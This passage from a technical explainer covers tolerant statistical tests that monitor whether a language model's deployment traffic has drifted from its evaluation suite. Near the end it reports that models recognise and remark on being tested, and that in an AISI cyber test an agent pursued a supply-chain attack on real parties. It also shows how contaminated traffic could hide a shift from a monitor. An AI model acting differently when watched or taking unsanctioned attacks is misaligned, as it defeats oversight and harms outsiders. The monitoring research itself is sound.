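An operator who can justify limits on R gets a better bound than arbitrary contamination allows. If the model fails on at most 10% of any new inputs, for example because a separate filter stops most of the dangerous ones, then 5% contamination raises a failure rate of 0.1% to at most 0.6%. If no kind of input is more than 20 times as common under R as under P, each kind can become at most 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times as common in deployment, so a failure rate of one in 100,000 would stay below two in 100,000. But the 20-fold limit rules out every topic missing from the evaluation, so it suits a stable service better than one that attracts new uses or determined attackers.

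An operator could also use a density band, which sets a separate limit at each input on how far the density may move. Liu and Briol consider this more interpretable than Huber's model and more natural for some shifts, such as heavier tails. For example, a band could allow the shares of coding and writing to move by five percentage points each, but the share of medical questions by only one, with no new topics. With the failure rates in the topic example, the overall failure rate could then rise by at most 0.02 × 5 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.4 percentage points. But Liu and Briol's test would not enforce the stricter medical limit, because its radius depends only on the band's total width.

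Knowledge of R can also shrink the radius of the KSD ball. Liu and Briol suggest that if contamination can occur only in a bounded region, the tester should maximize the Stein kernel over that region alone. In the normal example, the most influential inputs are at ±0.91, so knowing that contamination lies between −3 and 3 does not change the radius, but knowing that it lies beyond ±3 would lower the radius from 0.064 to 0.055.

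Often it is better to find out what R, the unfamiliar part, contains. Once the operator has estimated ε\*, they can estimate R by subtracting (1 − ε\*)P from Q and dividing by ε\*. Zhu and colleagues describe the same calculation for gamma-ray detectors, where physicists subtract the known spectrum of a source to recover the background radiation. In deployment A, R consists of the new topics. If graders check 300 replies on those topics and find no failures, the failure rate there is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If the 4.2% evaluation rate is exact, the highest plausible failure rate in deployment then falls from 13.8% to 3.9%.

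Deployment B shows why the operator should look at the content of R before grading it. Three quarters of R is coding and writing, and the evaluation already supplies failure rates for those topics, so only the new topics need fresh grades. This doesn't work if the prompts within coding and writing have also changed. A sample of 300 can support a limit of 1% on the rate of a common failure, but it gives almost no information about failures that occur once in 100,000 prompts.

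The operator can also work backwards from the largest acceptable rise in risk. If that rise is Δ, the bound gives

ε = Δ/(1 − r).

With r = 4.2% and Δ = 2 percentage points, ε is 2.1%. Deriving the tolerance from r and Δ gives it a meaning that a round number such as 5% lacks. It also makes the test cautious, since it will raise alarms over harmless contamination.

The usable tolerance is smaller than this for two reasons. First, the evaluation risk is an estimate. If 42 failures in 1,000 prompts are compatible with a true rate of 5.6%, and the operator wants to keep deployment below 6.2%, the formula allows only ε = 0.6%. Second, the tests tolerate more contamination than their nominal ε. In the earlier comparison, Schrab and Kim's test with a 5% tolerance could not detect distant contamination below 11.3%, even with unlimited data. In the same setting, an operator who wants alarms to start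 at 2.1% contamination would have to set the test's tolerance at 0.9%.

### Answers that change while the inputs stay the same

The bounds also assume that the model's expected loss on a given input is the same in deployment as in the evaluation. A change in the correct answers, which Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift, can break this assumption. In the earlier example of a new tax threshold, ε\* is zero and the bound reduces to r, but the failure rate on tax questions could rise from zero to 100%.

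Defining the Huber ball over pairs of inputs and losses restores the bound. If the joint distribution of prompts and graded outcomes has at most 5% contamination, the failure rate rises by at most five percentage points, whatever caused the change. But testing that hypothesis requires grades for deployment replies, and an operator who has those can monitor the failure rate directly.

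## How many samples a tolerance costs

An operator who sets a 5% tolerance still needs enough traffic to test it. Distinguishing 5% contamination from 5.01% would take a very large sample, so theorists leave a gap between the two hypotheses. In tolerant testing, the tester must raise no alarm if the distance between Q and P is at most ε₀, and must raise one if it is at least ε₁. Either answer is acceptable in between. The tolerance determines how many samples the tester needs to keep both error rates low for every Q outside the gap. Setting ε₀ = 0 gives the number needed to test whether Q equals P.

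Most of the known results use total variation distance. They are relevant to the Huber ball because contamination of at most 5% implies a total variation distance of at most 0.05.

### The price for a list of categories

For a known P with d categories, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, found that the required number of samples is about

√d/ε₁² + d × max{ε₀/ε₁², (ε₀/ε₁²)²},

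ignoring constants and a factor of log d. The first term is the cost of testing equality, and it grows only with the square root of the number of categories. The second term is the price of the tolerance, and it grows with the number of categories itself.

Kania and colleagues restate the result for a fixed sample size n, as the smallest gap ε₁ − ε₀ that a test can detect. It applies when n is at least about d.

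| Tolerance ε₀ | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/√n | d^(1/4)/√n, the same as for equality |
| Between 1/√n and √(d/n) | d^(1/4) × √ε₀ / n^(1/4) |
| About √(d/n) | √(d/n), the error in estimating the distance itself |

A tolerance ε₀ below about 1/√n therefore requires no extra samples. Suppose that all d categories have equal shares under P, and that the test adds up the absolute differences between observed and expected shares. Even if Q equals P, sampling error makes this sum positive. The tester can subtract its average value, but the sum still fluctuates by about 1/√n. An acceptable shift may put all its extra probability into one category, which raises the sum by about ε₀. If ε₀ is below 1/√n, the rise is too small to stand out from these fluctuations.

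An unacceptable shift may instead be spread over all the categories, so that each share changes by less than its sampling error. The sum then rises by only about ε₁²√(n/d). When ε₀ is above 1/√n, the test works only if this rise is larger than the rise caused by a concentrated acceptable shift. That requires ε₁²√(n/d) > ε₀, which gives n > dε₀²/ε₁⁴. This is the second term of the formula when ε₀ is larger than ε₁².

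The next table compares testing for equality with testing for a tolerance of ε₀ = 0.05, both at ε₁ = 0.10. The formula columns use √d/ε₁² for equality and d/(ε₁ − ε₀)² for the tolerance, omitting constants and logarithms. The other columns come from a direct calculation for equally common categories and 5% error rates, using the chi-square test for equality and the sum of absolute differences for the tolerance.

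| Categories | Equality, formula | Equality, direct | Tolerance 0.05, formula | Tolerance 0.05, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 600 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 65,000 |

The formulas are only a rough guide to actual sample sizes. The version with powers of ε₁ gives about 28,000 for the bottom row, instead of 400,000, because ε₁ is twice the gap and the formula raises it to the fourth power. But in both calculations, the tolerance adds far more samples with 1,000 categories than with ten. A monitor that sorts prompts into ten topics can use a tolerance of 5% with a few thousand prompts, whereas one with 1,000 narrow topics needs at least tens of thousands.

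These figures assume that the operator knows P exactly. If the operator has only a sample from P, Canonne and colleagues find that the tolerance requires a number of samples of the same order, but the tester needs that many from each distribution. Few evaluation suites have tens of thousands of prompts, so the operator may have to compare traffic with the suite itself.

Lowering the error rate, however, increases the sample size only slightly. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a tolerant test whose sample size is proportional to d + ln(1/δ), where d is the number of categories and δ is the probability of error. With 1,000 categories, lowering δ from 5% to 0.01% raises that sum from 1,003 to 1,009.

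### Why the chi-square test does badly

The chi-square test squares each difference in share, which exaggerates concentrated shifts. Suppose P has 1,000 equal categories and 5% of traffic moves into one of them. The statistic rises by about 2.5n. If instead half the categories grow by a fifth and half shrink by a fifth, the total variation distance is 0.10, but the statistic rises by only 0.04n. The first shift is acceptable but raises the statistic about sixty times as much as the second, unacceptable one, so no threshold can accept the first and reject the second.

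Kania and colleagues prove the point in a simpler model, in which the data are d independent normal measurements. The chi-square test and the sum of absolute values are both optimal for testing equality, up to constants. But the chi-square test keeps its power only for tolerances up to d^(1/4)/√n, while the sum of absolute values keeps it up to d^(1/2)/√n, which is 5.6 times as large when d is 1,000.

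The same factor appears with 1,000 equal categories. With the 3,000 samples that the formula gives for testing equality, the largest achievable tolerance is about 1.8 percentage points, while a chi-square test achieves about 0.3. Canonne and colleagues still use squared differences, but they divide each one by a quantity that increases with the estimated size of the difference, which keeps any single category from dominating the total.

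### Inputs without categories

For continuous inputs, Barron's impossibility result for equality tests also holds for tolerant tests. Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, show that if P and Q can be any two distributions on the real line, the two worst-case error rates of a tolerant total variation test add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin and ignoring the data.

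The problem is solvable if the densities are assumed to differ smoothly. For a single measurement between 0 and 1 and a difference with roughly one bounded derivative, Kania and colleagues find that the smallest detectable gap is n^(−2/5) when testing equality and rises to n^(−1/3) for larger tolerances. Ignoring constants, testing equality against a distance of 0.10 then needs about 300 samples, and testing a tolerance of 0.05 against a distance of 0.10 needs about 8,000. For tolerances up to about 1/√n, the detectable gap again shrinks at the same rate as for equality.

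Shi and colleagues offer another way out, which is to restrict the sets of inputs that the test examines. If the test examines only sets of the form "prompts longer than x words" or "prompts shorter than x words", it can raise an alarm when the shares of some such set in the two samples differ by more than

ε₀ + 2√[ln(4/δ)/(2n)],

where δ is the allowed error rate and n is the size of each sample. The limit on false alarms needs no assumption about P or Q. The guarantee against misses holds only if one of these sets shows the largest difference between the two distributions, for instance because longer prompts are always relatively more common in deployment. In that case, separating 0.05 from 0.10 with 5% error rates takes about 14,000 prompts from each distribution. A wrong assumption makes the test miss shifts but does not cause false alarms.

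### Contamination in many dimensions

Language-model monitors often represent each prompt by hundreds of numbers. Researchers have studied how contamination affects the number of samples needed in such high dimensions by assuming that the uncontaminated data are normally distributed. The tester then has to decide whether those data still have their old mean or covariance, while a fraction ε of the full data may come from any distribution.

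Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing*, study how many samples it takes to test the covariance matrix, which records how the d coordinates vary together. Detecting a fixed departure from the identity matrix takes on the order of d samples without contamination, but on the order of d² with any small fixed fraction of contamination. For prompts represented by 1,000 numbers, this raises the requirement from thousands of samples to millions. On the order of d² samples is also enough to estimate the whole covariance matrix despite the contamination, so testing loses its usual advantage over estimation.

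Their proof shows how contamination can hide a shift. Nine tenths of the data have covariance I + A, where I is the identity matrix and A is a small random change. The remaining tenth has covariance I − 9A. The average is

0.9(I + A) + 0.1(I − 9A) = I,

so the overall covariance looks unchanged. A group that controlled a tenth of the traffic could in principle conceal a change in the rest in this way.

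For the mean, the cost depends on whether the contaminator can see the other data. The usual test measures the length of the average of all the inputs. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, note that a single corrupted sample can fool it, even after the tester has removed obvious outliers. They compare an adaptive adversary, who sees the whole sample before changing a fraction ε of it, with an oblivious one, who has to choose the corrupted values in advance. For a shift of length a in the mean, the clean problem needs about √d/a² samples, and the adaptive one needs about

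max{√d/a², dε²/a⁴}.

With d = 1,000, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give about 3,000 samples without contamination, 5,000 against an oblivious adversary and 25,000 against an adaptive one, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Attackers normally can't read other users' prompts, so a monitor usually faces an oblivious adversary. The middle figure applies to that case, but the test that achieves it takes too long to run. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues give evidence that every fast test needs the larger number of samples even against an oblivious adversary, and they present a fast test that works with that many. Keeping the traffic secret therefore does little in practice to reduce the number of samples a monitor needs.

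All these results depend on the normal model, which prompt embeddings may not follow. The results are a warning about high-dimensional monitoring, but they can't be used to set a sample size.

### Misjudging the contamination level

When the operator has two specific candidates in mind, Huber's clipped likelihood ratio test is optimal. The number of samples it needs is, up to a constant, one divided by the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions in the least favourable pair. That squared distance is the sum, over all categories, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two distributions' shares.

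*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* shows that the number of samples needed can change abruptly with ε. The proof uses two distributions on three categories, which we can treat as topics. Ordinary traffic is half coding and half writing. During an attack campaign, it is 49.9% coding, 50.08% writing and 0.02% attack prompts.

| Contamination allowed (ε) | Order of the sample size |
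|---|---|
| None | 5,000 |
| 0.016% | 340,000 |
| 0.020% | 1,600,000 |

Ordinary traffic contains no attack prompts, so these prompts carry nearly all the evidence. At ε = 0.020%, contamination can add just enough of them to ordinary traffic to match the campaign, and the tester has to rely on the tiny differences in coding and writing. At 0.016%, contamination can't add enough, so the attack prompts still carry some information. As the shares in this construction shrink, even a proportionally negligible change in ε can multiply the required sample size by a power of 1/ε. An operator who knows only a range for the contamination has to plan for its upper end, so they may collect far more data than necessary.

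Guessing too low can be worse. Suppose the operator builds the test for 0.016% stray attack prompts, but ordinary traffic contains 0.020%. Each attack prompt counts as evidence for the campaign, and the extra ones are enough to make the average evidence per prompt favour the campaign instead of ordinary traffic. The test's error rate then tends to 100% as the sample grows.

This breakdown matters less if ε is a limit set by policy. Traffic with 0.020% contamination exceeds a tolerance of 0.016%, so an operator who meant that limit strictly might want an alarm, even though it would wrongly indicate a campaign. The required sample size also isn't always so sensitive to ε. The paper proves that changing ε by order ε² alters the sample size by at most a constant factor. A contamination level below one ninth of the squared Hellinger distance between the original candidates doesn't change the order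 of the sample size.

### Comparing the contamination models

The same paper compares how many samples are needed to separate two candidates under Huber, subtractive and total variation contamination. The numbers can differ greatly at the same ε, but rescaling ε nearly removes the difference. Up to constant factors, total variation contamination at level ε requires no more samples than Huber contamination at 2ε, or subtractive contamination at slightly more than 2ε. Huber contamination at ε requires no more samples than subtractive contamination at slightly more than ε. Letting the adversary see the data first is equivalent to a small change in ε.

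When the question is whether Q lies in a particular ball, it would be a mistake to substitute a more convenient ball and adjust the tolerance. The comparison concerns two well-separated candidates, and the sample size depends only on the hardest pair of distributions near them. In a membership test, as Kania and colleagues point out, the alternative surrounds the null on every side, so Huber's theory doesn't apply.

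The balls also differ in ways that rescaling cannot remove. For example, losing a very rare topic barely changes the total variation distance but raises ε\* to 1. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* proves that the total variation ball contains the other two at the same ε, but that no other inclusion holds in general, whatever constants multiply the tolerances.

Testing membership of the Huber ball can therefore take many more samples than the total variation rates suggest. Take 1,000 equally common categories again, and suppose that the test must separate ε\* ≤ 0.05 from ε\* ≥ 0.10. A single category may have lost 5% of its share in the first case and 10% in the second, leaving it with 0.095% or 0.090% of traffic. Distinguishing those shares with 5% error rates takes about four million prompts, even if the operator knows which category to watch. With ten equally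 common categories instead of 1,000, it takes about 40,000.

### Cheaper distances

The usual reply to these figures is that the operator can measure the tolerance with another distance. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, show that a tolerance defined by the chi-square divergence,

χ²(Q, P) = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ,

adds nothing to the order of the sample size when P is known. A test can separate a divergence of at most ε²/4 from a total variation distance of at least ε with about √d/ε² samples. For ε = 0.10 and 1,000 categories, that is 3,000 samples.

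But this tolerance is small and uneven. A divergence of 0.0025, the limit for ε = 0.10, allows a topic with a 10% share to grow to 11.5%, and one with a 0.1% share to grow to only about 0.26%. It allows no new topics, because a topic that has zero share under P makes the divergence infinite if it appears. The total variation distance within the limit is at most 0.025. The reduction in sample size also disappears when the tester has only a sample from P. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed then grows almost in proportion to the number of categories, as it does for a total variation tolerance.

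Testing with the Euclidean distance between the lists of shares requires even fewer samples. The number is of order 1/ε² whether the tester knows P or only has a sample from it, and it doesn't depend on the number of categories. This distance is the MMD with the same-topic kernel. With any bounded kernel, the sampling error of MMD falls as 1/√n in any dimension, so separating an MMD of 0.05 from one of 0.10 takes a moderate constant times 1/0.05² = 400 samples.

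The test needs few samples because the Euclidean distance can be small even when the distribution changes a lot. Suppose that P has 1,000 equally likely categories and that every prompt in deployment falls into one of 1,000 new ones, also equally likely. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Euclidean distance is √(2,000 × 0.001²) = 0.045, so a test with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept the complete replacement of the traffic. A kernel that treats related topics as similar can detect the change better if the new topics are unlike the old ones as a group, so the choice of kernel affects the result more than the sample size does.

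An operator can also check the source of individual prompts. Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, observe that ordinary robust tests fail once the contaminated fraction exceeds the distance they are meant to detect. In their model, the tester can check whether a chosen sample came from the source of interest. A monitor might use account records for these checks, to test whether established users' prompts still follow P when new users send half the traffic. With 1,000 categories and a distance of 0.10, their rates give about 200,000 prompts but only about 200 checks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the operator checked every prompt, about 6,000 would be enough.

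## Applying the test to a language model's traffic

Most of the sample sizes above assume independent inputs that fall into known categories. A language model's operator has to create the categories, and the prompts are often not independent. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of a tolerance test on a language model's traffic, but researchers have tried several related methods. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) tests for equality on simulated counts of prompts to a bank's assistant. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes repeated equality tests on a model's replies, using e-values to combine the evidence over time. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues at Microsoft (2026)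 score how closely an evaluation set matches real use, but they provide no limit on false alarms.

### Why prompts are difficult to test

The kernel Stein discrepancy requires a formula for P, and none exists for prompts. A language model can assign a probability to any text, but that probability reflects the model's training text, not the prompts that a particular service receives.

Evaluation suites also differ from real use, partly because developers choose prompts that are difficult or dangerous. Suites on ordinary subjects can differ from it too. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared benchmark questions about climate change with real conversations. The benchmarks emphasised science and looking up facts, while users asked broader, more practical questions. Combining suites doesn't necessarily bring them closer to real use. In the comparison by Kaur,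 AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from real queries (0.014 to 0.020).

Real prompts often come in near-identical groups. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) calls a WildChat conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations in the collection share its exact first 500 characters. The number of such conversations rose sharply after September 2024. One script can therefore contribute hundreds of prompts that a test would treat as independent evidence.

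Topics also change over time. In the WildChat data behind *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, one category grew from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 46% in April and 60% in June, so all the other categories together fell from 66% to 40%. With January as P and June as Q, the smallest contamination level ε\* is therefore at least 0.39, apart from sampling error. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people's topics became steadily more varied, especially after the release of GPT-4o, and that they asked more about health and mental health. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more explicit formatting instructions.

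### Three ways to represent a prompt

Two prompts rarely have the same wording, so a monitor has to compare summaries of them. One option is an embedding, a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator can then apply a kernel test with a tolerance to the embeddings.

The operator can also have a language model sort the prompts into topics and keep only the counts. Levit and colleagues built a similar system for Microsoft's productivity software. It describes each request by 21 characteristics, such as intent, subject and length. A language model assigns 17 of them inside the protected environment where the requests are stored, and only these labels leave it. Analysts can then compare evaluation sets with real use without reading the requests.

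A third representation is the score of a classifier trained on earlier data to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs. The operator chooses a cutoff and finds the share of evaluation inputs, and the share of deployment inputs, that score as more evaluation-like than the cutoff. The operator then checks whether the deployment share is at least 1 − ε times the evaluation share.

| Representation | Main strength | Main weakness |
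|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Retains details that nobody thought to list | The kernel's tolerance corresponds only loosely to a contamination fraction |
| Topic counts | An alarm names the topic that has lost share | Changes within a topic are invisible |
| Classifier's score | Concentrates on the inputs that differ most | Needs separate training data and may respond to mere formatting |

### What a representation preserves

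Let f(x) be the feature that the monitor records for input x, such as its topic. Take any set B of feature values, and let A be the set of inputs whose feature lies in B. If Q lies in the Huber ball around P, then

Q(A) ≥ (1 − ε) P(A).

Q(A) is the share of deployment features that fall in B, and P(A) is the share of evaluation features that fall in B. The inequality holds for every B, so the distribution of deployment features lies in the Huber ball around the distribution of evaluation features, with the same ε.

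So if the features lie outside the ball, the inputs do too. An alarm on the features is therefore also an alarm on the inputs, with the same limit on false alarms. This holds even if the labelling model makes mistakes or gives somewhat random answers, as long as it treats a given prompt the same way in both samples. An operator that upgrades the labelling model has to relabel the evaluation as well, because otherwise the recorded shares could change even though users send the same prompts as before.

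The converse is false, because many different inputs can have the same feature. Levit and colleagues generated synthetic requests to match the characteristics of real ones. They then gave a language model some typical signs of synthetic text and asked it to tell 100 synthetic requests from 100 human ones. It labelled 91% of the human requests and 61% of the synthetic ones as human. This difference of 30 percentage points means the total variation distance between the two kinds of text is at least 0.30, apart from sampling error. Some of that distance may arise because the human requests came from users who had left feedback, but matching the recorded characteristics clearly did not make the texts match.

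The score of a perfect classifier preserves ball membership in both directions, because the smallest contamination level, ε\*, depends only on the density ratio q(x)/p(x), and the score determines that ratio exactly. The scores and the inputs therefore have the same ε\*. A trained classifier only approximates this score, so the absence of an alarm remains inconclusive.

### A monitor based on topic counts

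The tolerance null is simple to test on topics. If every topic keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its evaluation share, every combination of topics does too, so the monitor only has to check the topics one at a time:

1. Label the evaluation prompts, and set a floor of (1 − ε)pⱼ for each topic, where pⱼ is the topic's share.
2. Label n deployment prompts with the same model, and count each topic.
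3. For each topic, calculate the probability of a count as low as the observed one if the true share were exactly at the floor.
4. Raise an alarm if this probability is at most α/K for any of the K topics.

If the null is true, each topic triggers an alarm with probability at most α/K, so the total false alarm rate is at most α, even though the counts are not independent.

With three topics and α = 5%, each topic has a limit of 1.67%. The next table gives the alarm levels for ε = 10% and 10,000 deployment prompts.

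| Topic | Evaluation share | Floor | Alarm at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 45% | 43.9% |
| Writing | 30% | 27% | 26.1% |
| Medical | 20% | 18% | 17.18% |

Suppose that medical questions make up 17.2% of the deployment prompts. This is below the floor of 18%, but if the true share were exactly 18%, a share this low would still occur about 1.9% of the time. That is above the limit of 1.67%, so there is no alarm. If the operator had decided to test only medical questions, the limit would be 5%, and 17.2% would trigger an alarm. A share of 12% triggers an alarm in either case, because it would be practically impossible if the true share were 18%.

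The true medical share has to fall to about 16.9% to trigger an alarm 80% of the time. That is a loss of 16%, while the operator tolerates only 10%. Under the same limit, a topic with a 1% share would have to lose about 37% of that share. A list of many small topics therefore makes the monitor much less sensitive, as the earlier results on sample size suggest.

New topics have no floor, because their evaluation share is zero. They trigger an alarm only by displacing old ones. The operator can detect them sooner by adding a fourth test, which checks whether the old topics together make up at least 90% of traffic. With α/4 for each test, the fourth raises an alarm when the combined share is 89.3% or less. It would detect new topics about 80% of the time once they reached 10.9% of traffic. If the new topics took share from all three old ones in proportion, the original tests would reach the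 same detection rate only when new topics made up about 13% of traffic.

These alarm levels also treat the evaluation shares as exact, which is correct if the operator wants to know whether traffic still resembles that particular suite. If the suite is a sample of 1,000 prompts from P, its 20% medical share is uncertain, and the alarm level for medical questions falls from 17.2% to about 15.4%. The 12% share would still trigger an alarm.

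In a simulated example from Ba, a bank's chatbot receives 5,000 messages in each of two weeks, and the shares of its five topics change from 25%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 15% to 33%, 22%, 18%, 15% and 12%. An equality test would raise an alarm, because its statistic is about 90, far above the threshold of 9.5. The topic monitor with ε = 15% would not, because the largest proportional loss, from 15% to 12%, is not significantly more than the tolerance allows. With ε = 10%, the result would be borderline.

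### Repeated prompts and repeated checks

The probabilities in the table hold only if the prompts are independent. Suppose instead that the 10,000 prompts consist of 500 groups of 20, with all the prompts in a group about the same topic. The random error in each share is then about 4.5 (√20) times as large. If the true medical share is exactly 18%, the chance of a false alarm for that topic rises from 1.7% to about 32%.

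The operator could keep one random prompt from each group, such as an account or template. With 500 prompts left, the alarm level for medical questions would be about 14.3%, so a share of 12% would still trigger an alarm. But keeping one prompt per group changes what Q means, and the operator has to select the evaluation prompts in the same way. It also hides repetition, since an attacker's script that sends the same prompt 10,000 times would count once. Alternatively, the operator could keep every prompt and estimate the random error by resampling whole groups, so that all 10,000 prompts would count.

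Weekly checks add false alarms. Ba calculates that a 5% test repeated for 52 weeks raises at least one false alarm with probability 93% if the weeks are independent. To keep that probability at 5% for the year, the operator can divide the limit by 52 as well as by the number of topics. In the example with independent prompts, this lowers the alarm level for medical questions only slightly, from 17.2% to 16.7%. An operator who wants to check after every prompt could use an anytime-valid test instead.

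### Setting the tolerance from past traffic

An operator could measure how much the topic shares varied between past weeks that caused no concern and set ε slightly above that. Normal variation would then not trigger the monitor.

Random error can make this variation look larger than it is. Suppose there are 100 topics with a 1% share each, and the operator compares two weeks of 10,000 prompts each. Even if nothing has changed, the topic with the largest apparent loss will typically show a drop of about 30% of its share. The operator should therefore use a few large topics, or the lower confidence limit for each week's ε\* instead of the raw estimate.

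Seasonal changes are harder to accommodate. If homework questions make up 30% of traffic for nine months of the year and 10% during the other three, their average share is 25%. Their holiday share is 60% below that average, so a monitor that uses the yearly average as P would need a tolerance of at least 60% to avoid raising an alarm, and would then detect very few other shifts. Using a separate P for term and holidays solves this, provided the operator also recalculates the evaluation's failure rate for each season.

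Williams and colleagues faced a related choice in selecting past conversations for their forecasts. A long window covers more kinds of use and more seasonal variation, but recent traffic may be closer to what the next model will receive. They used a long window and later concluded that a recent one might have been better. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single deployment than between consecutive deployments, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. A tolerance based on two adjacent weeks could therefore be too small for ordinary variation over a few months.

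Past traffic also can't show how much change is safe. If an attack had been growing slowly for a year, a tolerance based on that year's traffic would allow it to keep growing at the same rate. A monitor that replaced P with last week's traffic every week might never raise an alarm, however far the traffic moved from the original evaluation.

### Setting the tolerance from the permitted rise in risk

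The alternative is to derive ε from the largest acceptable rise in the failure rate. In the earlier example, a permitted rise of two percentage points gave ε = 2.1%. With 10,000 prompts and three topics, the monitor would then raise an alarm when the medical share fell to about 18.7%. Many services' traffic probably varies more than that from month to month.

When the two methods disagree in this way, raising ε to the level of past variation would stop the alarms but also give up the limit on risk. It is often better to treat old and new topics differently. The evaluation provides failure rates for the old topics, so the operator doesn't need to assume the worst case for them. If five percentage points of traffic move from coding questions (2% failure rate) to medical questions (10%), the overall failure rate rises by 0.4 points. If those five points move to new topics instead, it could rise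 by nearly five.

The operator could therefore allow large changes among old topics and keep the 2.1% limit for new ones. With 10,000 prompts, a single test at the 5% level would raise an alarm once new topics made up about 2.3% of the sample. This works only if the failure rate within each old topic stays the same, which the operator cannot check from topic counts.

Forecasts by Williams and colleagues suggest that ordinary changes in traffic do much less harm than the worst case. They estimate that if their simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have been off by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Most of the categories had rates well below 0.3%, so a worst-case shift of 2.1% could have made them many times higher. But this evidence comes from one change of model, with no reported change in who was attacking it, and the factor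 doesn't limit what a determined attacker could do.

Each week's result is also more informative if the operator reports the smallest ε at which the test does not reject. In the topic monitor, this is 9.9% when the observed medical share is 17.2%, and 36% when the share is 12%. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) recommends a similar number, called a robustness value, for a test of whether two variables are related after accounting for a text. The test allows for the information that an embedding of the text may lose. In one example, the ordinary test rejects with a p-value below 10⁻⁸, but the robust test stops rejecting once the tolerance for bias exceeds 0.087. A reader who considers a bias of 0.10 plausible would know not to rely on the rejection.

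### How far evaluations are from real use

Studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, give an idea of the distance between P and Q. In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked models which ones were tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random deployment transcript. The best result among nine models was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acts as an agent.

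An AUC sets a lower limit on v, the total variation distance between the distributions of evaluation and deployment transcripts. Suppose the model classifies a transcript as a test whenever its score exceeds some cutoff, which flags a fraction t of the evaluation transcripts and a fraction u of the deployment transcripts. By the definition of total variation distance, t − u is at most v.

The AUC is the area under the curve that plots t against u as the cutoff varies. That curve can never rise above the line t = u + v or above t = 1, so the area a under it satisfies

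a ≤ 1 − (1 − v)²/2.

Solving for v gives

v ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2a).

For a = 0.83, the total variation distance is at least 0.42. The smallest contamination level is never less than this distance, so a tolerance null for these transcripts would be false at any ε below 0.42.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and data, using 413 transcripts from current evaluations and 333 from public collections of real use.

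| Result | AUC | Total variation distance, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 12 models in Li and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Best overall in Needham and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Highest of 12 models in Li and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Best on agentic transcripts in Needham and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The limits in the last column describe the same kind of gap but come from different detectors, so a lower limit may only mean that the detector was weaker. Among each company's models, the newest had the highest AUC.

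The figures don't measure the distance between prompts alone, because a transcript also contains the model's replies. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the deployment transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Some of the measured distance may therefore come from differences in writing style between models. The public collections may also differ from any one company's traffic.

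Williams and colleagues avoided both problems by using ChatGPT traffic and having GPT-5.2 write the replies in every group. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from production. The share classified as tests was therefore about 95% lower in production, so ε\* was at least 0.94. The evaluations included competition mathematics, coding tasks and tests for scheming. The classifier's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

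Such signs may be harmless, but a model can use them to behave differently in a test. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated 26.8% of the time in the scheming evaluations, compared with 0.018% in production. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. It also cites a warning that prompt format can mislead methods that look for this awareness inside a model.

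### Tests that differ in more than their prompts

A test's environment can differ from deployment even when the prompts are realistic. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* describes cyber tests in which the institute deliberately gave AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In July 2026, some of the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people use).

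A monitor that compares only prompts would not detect that the filters were off or that the agent had internet access. The operator can include these settings as part of each input, so that P and Q are distributions of prompts together with tools and filters. Then, if every test ran without filters and every deployment runs with them, ε\* is 1. This correctly describes the shift, but the filters may well make deployment safer than the test.

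### Evaluations built from real traffic

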